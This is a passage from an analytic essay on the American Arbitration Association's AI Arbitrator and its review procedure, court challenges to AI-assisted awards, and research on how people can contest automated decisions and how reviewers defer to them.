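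On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit, began offering an "AI Arbitrator", which drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review and sign. The association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the system to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. The association developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The system runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a summary of an article in The Verge.

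The American Arbitration Association promised to extend the AI Arbitrator to more industries and larger claims in 2026, but by the summer it had not announced either change on its own pages. Under its *Release Notes* of 9 July, the platform accepts only claims for money and excludes binding arbitration in California. The main addition in 2026 was a separate product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction before that party files a case.

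### Two delays that overlap

Construction disputes are a reasonable place to start using AI arbitrators because most of the evidence is written down in schedules, invoices and emails. But even if the documents establish every date, they may not show who caused a delay.

Suppose Sato hires Byrne to refit a café by 1 June. Sato should have chosen the floor tiles by 1 April but chose them on 15 April. Byrne's electrician should have started on 1 April but arrived on 11 April. The flooring and the wiring can happen at the same time, but Byrne needs both finished before fitting the counter. The café is ready on 15 June, 14 days late. Under the contract, Byrne owes Sato $400 for each day of delay Byrne causes, and Sato owes Byrne $300 for each day Sato causes.

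If Sato had chosen the tiles on time, the café would still have been ten days late because of the electrician. If the electrician had come on time, it would still have been 14 days late because of the tiles. So the tiles are a but-for cause of four days' delay, and the electrician is a but-for cause of none. For the other ten days, either delay would have been enough alone, like Marsh's gravel and Vega's timber on the blocked road. Construction lawyers call this concurrent delay. The result depends on who bears the ten shared days:

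| Who bears the ten shared days | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither pays for them | Sato pays Byrne $1,200 |
| Sato | Sato pays Byrne $4,200 |
| Byrne | Byrne pays Sato $2,800 |

American tribunals often choose the first option, which gives the contractor extra time but no money. Byrne could argue for the second by saying there was no point in hurrying the electrician while the floor was held up. An email from early April might show whether Byrne decided that at the time or thought of it afterwards.

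### From filing to signature

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and the association's main page on the tool, *AI Arbitrator*, describe the procedure:

1. Byrne files the claim online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500. Sato has ten business days to agree. If Sato refuses, Byrne gets the fee back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it.
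2. Byrne and Sato take turns to send in arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn. The program and the human arbitrator may consider nothing else.
3. The program summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and that side can correct the summary.
4. The program then summarises the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline. Both sides can comment on this for the arbitrator.
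5. The arbitrator reviews and edits the program's summaries of the key issues, and can respond to its analysis of each one. The program then drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, and signs the award. It is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The program also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster. If either party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that arbitrator and the program appoints another.

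The third and fourth steps let Byrne correct the record before anyone reaches a verdict, which Costa could not do with the answers that Verisk's software took from a recorded statement. Suppose the timeline dates the tile choice to 5 April instead of 15 April. Sato's delay would appear to be four days instead of 14, and most of the wait would look like Byrne's fault. Byrne can point to the email with the right date, so the error doesn't affect the verdict.

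The parties can't correct the reasoning in the same way, because they see neither the program's analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. If the analysis assigns the ten shared days to Byrne, Byrne first learns of it from the signed award. Ordinary arbitrators seldom show the parties a draft either, and the losing side would use one to argue the case again. After the award, each party has ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator could correct a calculation that multiplied the ten days by the wrong rate, but could not reconsider who should bear them.

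A person also needs to read the original documents because what the program shows can be wrong or incomplete. According to the July release notes, the platform may sometimes wrongly indicate that the claimant never submitted a position statement, or may show no case summary. An arbitrator who read only the summary page might then think Byrne had made no argument. Users who notice either problem are asked to contact the association, which will confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

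### What the association has published

The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The association has not published the list of awards. In *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* (2025), construction lawyers Evenchik, Brauer and Martin ask which cases were used and who won them, since a tool trained mostly on contractors' victories might favour contractors.

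An arbitrator writes an award after settling the facts, so a program trained on awards learns how to get from settled facts to a result. It probably learns less about deciding which of two conflicting emails to believe.

No accuracy figure appears to be public. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that if the AI "gets it wrong," the human arbitrator is responsible for catching the mistake. As with Liability Navigator, a blind test on old cases would show how often the AI's drafts match what human arbitrators decide on their own.

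The association hasn't published the number of cases either. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026. This makes the published savings hard to interpret. In October 2025, before the launch, the association said early testing showed cases ending 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. Its main page later gave the same figures as "early results". It has not said how many cases or simulations they come from.

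Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a second estimate from the association, that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, or by 40% to 50%. But if the parties use all the time the rules allow, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. A case can finish in 45 calendar days only if the parties file early. The platform now helps a little by making later deadlines earlier when a stage finishes ahead of time.

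Filing a claim or counterclaim costs $2,500. The National Law Review reports a cap of $25,000 on claims, although the rules don't include one. If Byrne claims $4,200, the fee is about 60% of that, and Sato would pay another $2,500 to counterclaim for the ten shared days. The award can require the loser to pay these fees.

### Overturning an award in court

If Byrne thinks the award is wrong, a court probably won't help. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a judge can overturn an award for fraud, corruption, evident bias, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties granted. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that parties can't add grounds by contract, and in 2013 that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands even if the court thinks it is seriously wrong. So a judge who thought the arbitrator had misjudged the ten shared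 days would normally have to leave the award alone.

At least one party has argued that relying on AI falls within these grounds. LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to set aside an association arbitrator's decision in favour of Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. The arbitration was an ordinary one that predated the AI Arbitrator, and neither party had agreed to let software draft anything. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI, and had therefore committed misconduct and exceeded his powers.

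The evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was circumstantial. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an account by SVAMC, an arbitration centre in Silicon Valley, the 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the winter holidays. The petition alleged that the award contained facts that were not in the record, and that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. A law clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyer also asked ChatGPT whether a person had written one of the paragraphs. It replied that the paragraph's awkward and repetitive style suggested AI (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). That is poor evidence, since people also write that way.

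The court never ruled on the argument. In December 2025 it dismissed the petition because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 required for a federal court to hear it on other grounds. For the same reasons, a federal court usually could not hear a dispute under $25,000, so Byrne would probably have to go to state court.

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in which the arbitrator's AI tool had invented every legal citation, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The judgment allows arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it determine the decision. An American court might not follow it. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg he doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

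Byrne's case would be weaker than LaPaglia's in one respect, because Byrne and Sato agreed to let the program make a "preliminary decision". But they also agreed that a human would review it. If the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, Byrne could argue that nobody did the job the parties had agreed on. This would be hard to prove, because the parties promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. Byrne could ask for the case documents, but the association decides which ones are confidential, and the draft may be one of them. After the Quebec case, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raised the same problem of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are no invented citations to reveal it.

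California has tried to prevent the problem with a statute, SB 574, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). The bill sent to the governor still barred arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from the January version that arbitrations based in California could not use the association's tool. By July, the platform had already excluded binding arbitration in the state, without giving a reason. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the federal act, which generally overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration.

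### A signature and a contract clause

The most obvious objection is that the human arbitrator will just sign what the program drafts. *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay the association published in May, replies that arbitrators will know they are part of an important experiment and will be "extra vigilant". That may well be true for the first 20 cases, but it is less reassuring for an arbitrator's two hundredth, when automation bias is likely to matter.

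The platform's design gives the association a better reply. Unlike the insurance adjuster with a long queue and no footage, the arbitrator has the whole file and clear authority to rewrite the draft. The platform also requires feedback on the key issues before the arbitrator can go on to the amounts, though until July a fault let arbitrators skip this step. It would help to know how often arbitrators change the result, as it would for claims adjusters.

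The second objection concerns consent. The association stresses that both sides must opt in and that anyone who refuses gets an ordinary arbitrator. But a large contractor could write consent into its standard subcontract, long before any dispute. The rules don't make clear whether a subcontractor who signed this could still refuse later. Accepting only consent given after a dispute arises would solve this.

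Cost can also put pressure on people. If ordinary arbitration would cost Byrne more than the $4,200 at stake, refusing the program may mean giving up the claim. The association's supporters can argue that without a cheaper process, Byrne might have no practical way to bring the claim at all. That defence depends on the program being about as accurate as ordinary arbitration, and the association has published no evidence that it is.

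Repeat users may have another advantage. The Resolution Simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, according to the law firm Dechert. A contractor with dozens of disputes could test different versions of its argument on the simulator and file the one that did best. A homeowner with one dispute might not think of that. The platform does expect homeowners to use it, since it began recording in July whether either party is one.

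## What evidence should overturn a verdict

Ruiz, Novak and Byrne can each, in some circumstances, ask a person to review a verdict. The rules that allow this rarely specify what should change the reviewer's mind. Freiesleben and colleagues, who distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, have worked out which evidence should be enough. They rely only on principles the decision maker already accepts, because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court.

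One crash, with invented figures, illustrates their account. Adler is driving on a road with a 50 km/h limit when Moreau pulls out of a side street and they collide. Adler loses $40,000 and Moreau $10,000. The program that Moreau's insurer uses puts 55% of the fault on Adler, mainly because the file gives Adler's speed as 58 km/h. The law there bars compensation for anyone more than 50% at fault, so the insurer refuses to pay Adler.

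### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches the hidden fact that the decision maker cares about, such as whether a student cheated or a driver was mostly to blame. A decision is epistemically correct if the person's data warrant it, given how much risk of error the decision maker accepts. Suppose 80 out of 100 drivers with files exactly like Adler's were mostly to blame, and the insurer refuses a driver whenever the chance of this is above half. Refusing all 100 would be epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect for the 20 who were not mostly to blame.

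The insurer's actual decision can differ from both, because it comes from a model's estimate and from whatever the file contains, and either may be wrong. (Whether Adler was "mostly to blame" is less clearly a fact than whether a student cheated. The cutoff at least turns the split into a yes-or-no question, and the judgement of careful people with all the evidence can stand in for the truth.)

This gives four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

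| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision does not match the truth | Evidence the program never used |
| Epistemic | The decision does not match what the person's correct data warrant | A wrong input, or equally good models that disagree |
| "Somewhere" contestable | The program decides a similar case wrongly | A counterfactual explanation or Anchors, plus a sound rule of thumb |
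| "Somewhere" inaccurate | The program's estimate for a similar case is off | LIME, plus a sound rule of thumb |

### Why explanations show only an error nearby

The last two rows cover the methods researchers usually offer to people who want to understand an automated decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the data that would have reversed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public set of 1,000 German loan applicants. The model turned down an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't improve the chance of approval, so something is wrong.

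Suppose the insurer tells Adler that at 59 km/h the program would have returned 48%. It is absurd that a faster driver would have been better off, but the mistake could be either refusing Adler at 58 or paying somebody at 59, and in the second case Adler has no complaint. The explanation shows that the program makes a mistake near Adler's case, but not that it made one in Adler's case.

LIME, another popular method, varies the data slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each input a weight. If the weight for speed is negative, so that driving faster lowers a driver's fault, some of the program's estimates must be wrong. This evidence is weaker still, because an estimate can be wrong without changing any decision. If the program puts the chance that Adler was mostly to blame at 80% and the right figure is 60%, the insurer refuses either way.

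Anchors finds conditions that almost guarantee the same result for similar cases, such as "over 55 km/h on a main road". Adler may know a sound rule that conflicts with this, for instance that a driver hit by someone who ran a stop sign is never mostly at fault. Any case that meets the conditions and also falls under the rule gets the wrong result. If Moreau had run a stop sign, the rule would settle Adler's case without the explanation. If Moreau had not, the conflict concerns other drivers.

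All of this assumes that the rule of thumb is right, and such rules often fail. For example, a bank may properly lend to an 18-year-old and not to a 17-year-old, even though it seems fair to treat nearly identical people alike.

### A wrong speed and a second dashcam

Suppose Adler told the insurer "48" and the transcription software wrote "58". If the program returns 35% for 48 km/h, Adler is due $26,000. Freiesleben and colleagues count this as grounds for reversal, and the insurer could object only by questioning the model it relies on. To make the argument, Adler has to see the recorded speed and find out what the program returns for the correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues call the ability to test other inputs what-if access, and would allow it for a limited set of inputs.

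Adler also needs proof that the car was going 48 km/h, such as data from its event data recorder. Even with that proof, the correction may not overturn the refusal. If the program puts Adler's share of the blame at 52% at that speed, the refusal stands, though the amount Adler owes Moreau would fall from $5,500 to $5,200.

The second ground is evidence that was not available to the program. A passing driver's dashcam shows Moreau pulling out at night without headlights, and the program had no input for headlights. The refusal may have been justified by the file but no longer justified given the video. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal here to an old principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They prove that an ideal predictor makes, on average, no more wrong decisions with extra information than without it. Nobody knows how the lack of headlights would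 have affected the verdict of the insurer's program, so Adler has to persuade a person that it matters.

The proof doesn't cover evidence that one side has selected. Adler will submit the video of Moreau's dark headlights but not the one that shows a phone in Adler's hand. A reviewer who looks only at what Adler submits could end up further from the truth than the program was. Moreau has good reason to submit the evidence Adler leaves out.

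### Five models that disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting number, so the same developer could easily have produced a different model that scores just as well. When such models disagree about a person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Suppose five equally accurate models put Adler's share of the blame at 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 60%. Adler would get $28,000, $26,000 or $22,000 under the first three models and nothing under the other two.

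Two of the five models find Adler mostly to blame and three don't, so at least two fifths of them are wrong about Adler. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the fraction of models in the smaller group estimates a minimum for the chance that a model drawn at random from the same training process gets the case wrong. They assume that the inputs are correct and that the insurer has no good reason to think its own model better than the others.

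A chance of error of at least 40% makes the refusal very hard to defend. It doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since 55% might be the right answer, and it doesn't give the insurer a better figure. It seems a stronger reason to hand the case to a person than to pay Adler any particular sum. Five models is also a tiny sample, and two out of five is consistent with a true proportion anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

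Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller group's share the conflict ratio, which runs from 0, where all the models agree, to 0.5. In a test on artificial data, they closely estimated the true ratios using 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Models all trained on the same data missed much of the disagreement. Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to give the ratio to whoever uses the system, so that an adjuster knows which cases the model can't settle. But the ratio depends on which models count as equally good, and these experiments counted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was right about 78% of the time.

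Disagreement may also be less common than this suggests. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models of whether people released from Catalan prisons would reoffend. Two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold. If fault models behave the same way, few drivers could contest a verdict on this ground, but many of those who could would be near the threshold, where it matters most.

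Somebody also has to choose the five models. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) searched more than 2,000 versions of a model on each of four public datasets for one that reversed a given person's result, keeping only versions whose error was within 1% of the best model's. They found one for 4.6% to 48.5% of people, depending on the dataset. Extra checks on accuracy and fairness cut these figures only to 3.4% and 35.0%. So Adler's lawyer might well find a respectable model that clears Adler, and Moreau's insurer might find one that doesn't.

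Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore draw the comparison models at random, without looking at the person's data. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models, so that a reviewer can test a disputed decision on the version that made it. For one-off analyses, such as an expert's report to a court, they want the analyst to commit to a search plan in advance.

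### Enough to reopen, or enough to overturn

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person has the first kind, meaning signs of a serious possibility of error. This is a lower standard than that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who look for the second kind. The distinction removes part of the disagreement about explanations. The oddity at 59 km/h shouldn't get Adler paid, but it might reasonably prompt a review. However, most models err somewhere, so a rule that reopened every case with an oddity nearby could reopen nearly all of them.

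They differ more on discrimination. Huang and Grote think a counterfactual explanation is sometimes enough by itself to justify revoking a decision, such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". That is a fact about the applicant's own case, so the problem of errors in nearby cases doesn't arise. If Costa learned that the same statement given in English would have produced 10% instead of 20%, Costa would have a strong complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical grounds like this aside.

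But Costa would first have to get that particular explanation. Many changes could reverse any one decision, and a company can choose to disclose only those that reveal nothing embarrassing. The number of checks also grows quickly, because a model might treat people badly only when they have a certain combination of characteristics. Three characteristics that should be irrelevant make seven combinations, counting each one alone.

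The two accounts agree on wrong inputs. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is out of date. A counterfactual explanation would alert the applicant to the error only if it mentioned her debts, but the bank could show her the record. Both groups also want people to choose their own what-if questions. Huang and Grote would limit the number, since someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private data. They would also provide case workers who know what is worth asking, which could help Adler, who might never think to ask about braking.

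Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the insurer wants the right answer as much as Adler does. They admit that real disputes are often adversarial and leave open who would then supply the evidence and who would mediate. Huang and Grote treat the dispute as adversarial, because a company may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes. Their account is closer to a car insurance claim, but it has only two sides, the person judged and the company.

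### The other driver

Any correction to a fault split moves blame onto somebody, whereas a bank can reverse a loan refusal without taking a loan away from another customer. If Adler's appeal succeeds and Adler's share falls from 55% to 35%, Moreau's rises from 45% to 65%. Moreau then loses the $5,500 due from Adler, and Moreau's insurer owes Adler $26,000.

Some otherwise attractive remedies fail for this reason. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the equally good models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. They call this a built-in appeal. Under the same rule, the five models would give Adler 30% of the blame and Moreau 40%, the latter from the model that puts Adler at 60%. That leaves 30% unassigned. A company that insured both drivers could cover that 30% as the cost of its own uncertainty, but otherwise giving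 Adler the benefit of the doubt means assigning more blame to Moreau.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept automated authority only if they can get a "credible second look", with an accessible way to complain, an impartial reviewer and a remedy that works. When two drivers are involved, the reviewer has to be impartial between them as well as towards the program. Moreau's insurer would pay the $26,000, so it is badly placed to review the verdict.

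Moreau should hear about the appeal before anyone decides it. A useful notice would explain what Adler disputes, include the new evidence, say what Moreau could lose if the verdict changes, and give a deadline for replying. After the decision, both drivers should get the result and the reasons. This would add little work to most appeals, and a correction that can't affect either driver's share of the blame needs no notice.

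Both drivers also need the same evidence: the recorded speeds, the statements, every video, and the answers to each other's what-if questions. If Adler could ask ten questions in private, Adler could show the reviewer only the one that helped. Medical records have no bearing on who caused the crash, so the reviewer can keep them out of the exchange.

The burden of proof should shift to the insurer as the appeal proceeds. To reopen the case, Adler should need only some sign of a mistake, such as a note of the call in which Adler gave the speed as 48. The insurer, which holds the original recording, should then have to produce it. In the Horizon cases, some subpostmasters were wrongly convicted after being left to find faults in records that only the other side could open.

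To decide the split, the reviewer should ask which account is more likely on all the evidence, without giving extra weight to the program's first answer. Otherwise Moreau would keep an advantage just because the first verdict favoured Moreau. If nobody can establish whether Adler was doing 48 or 58, Adler should not lose money for speeding. In most American courts, a defendant who wants to reduce the payment has to prove the claimant's carelessness, and an insurer reverses that rule when it makes Adler disprove the speed in its file. Moreau has a fair interest in finality, since people make plans around a settlement, but a deadline for contesting the verdict protects that interest better than a presumption that the program was right.

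### Do explanations help people win?

Nobody appears to have published a direct experiment on this. A researcher could plant a wrong speed in half of a set of closed claims and ask volunteers to contest the verdicts as the blamed driver. Some would get only the verdict, some an explanation, and others the full record and the ability to run what-if tests. The researcher would count how many planted errors each group found and got corrected, and how many correct verdicts each group persuaded a reviewer to overturn.

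The closest evidence comes from litigation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people who got at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those who got none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases go to court and does not claim that access caused the wins. The coding may also widen the gap, because Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and those claimants probably had stronger cases anyway.

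Stewart also lists the points at which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason, a reason without the evidence to check it, or evidence but nowhere to appeal. The reviewer may have no clear standard, or a successful challenge may change nothing, as when an account stays closed after Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user. A better explanation fixes only the first problem, the lack of a reason.

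Explanations may even discourage valid challenges. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. In another 2021 study, Buçinca and colleagues reduced people's reliance on wrong advice by making them think about the problem first. Adler has a stronger motive to look for the flaw than the participants in such studies, who were taking advice rather than defending themselves, but a busy reviewer is more like the participants.

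### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Research on deference to automated systems is older than current AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways to help human judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually right, and concluded that helping them is not simple.

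Results from workplaces are more mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews several from before 2025. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. But an independent reviewer can also make a verdict worse. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to replace a recommended bail decision with a harsher one when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white.

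Lee and colleagues then ran their own field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two similarly accurate models to score applicants from 1 to 10, and the models gave different scores to 73% of them. For each application, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 points. That would be a sizeable advantage, since only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the officers may still have deferred modestly to the scores.

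The admissions officers read essays and recommendation letters, and used the score as a rough signal of where to look. An adjuster who sees "55%" gets something much closer to a finished answer, often with less to read. Lee and colleagues' design would work for fault splits too. An insurer with two equally accurate models could randomly choose which model's figure each adjuster sees, without giving any driver a model known to be worse. If the settled share rose by ten points whenever the displayed figure did, the adjusters would be adopting the program's verdict.
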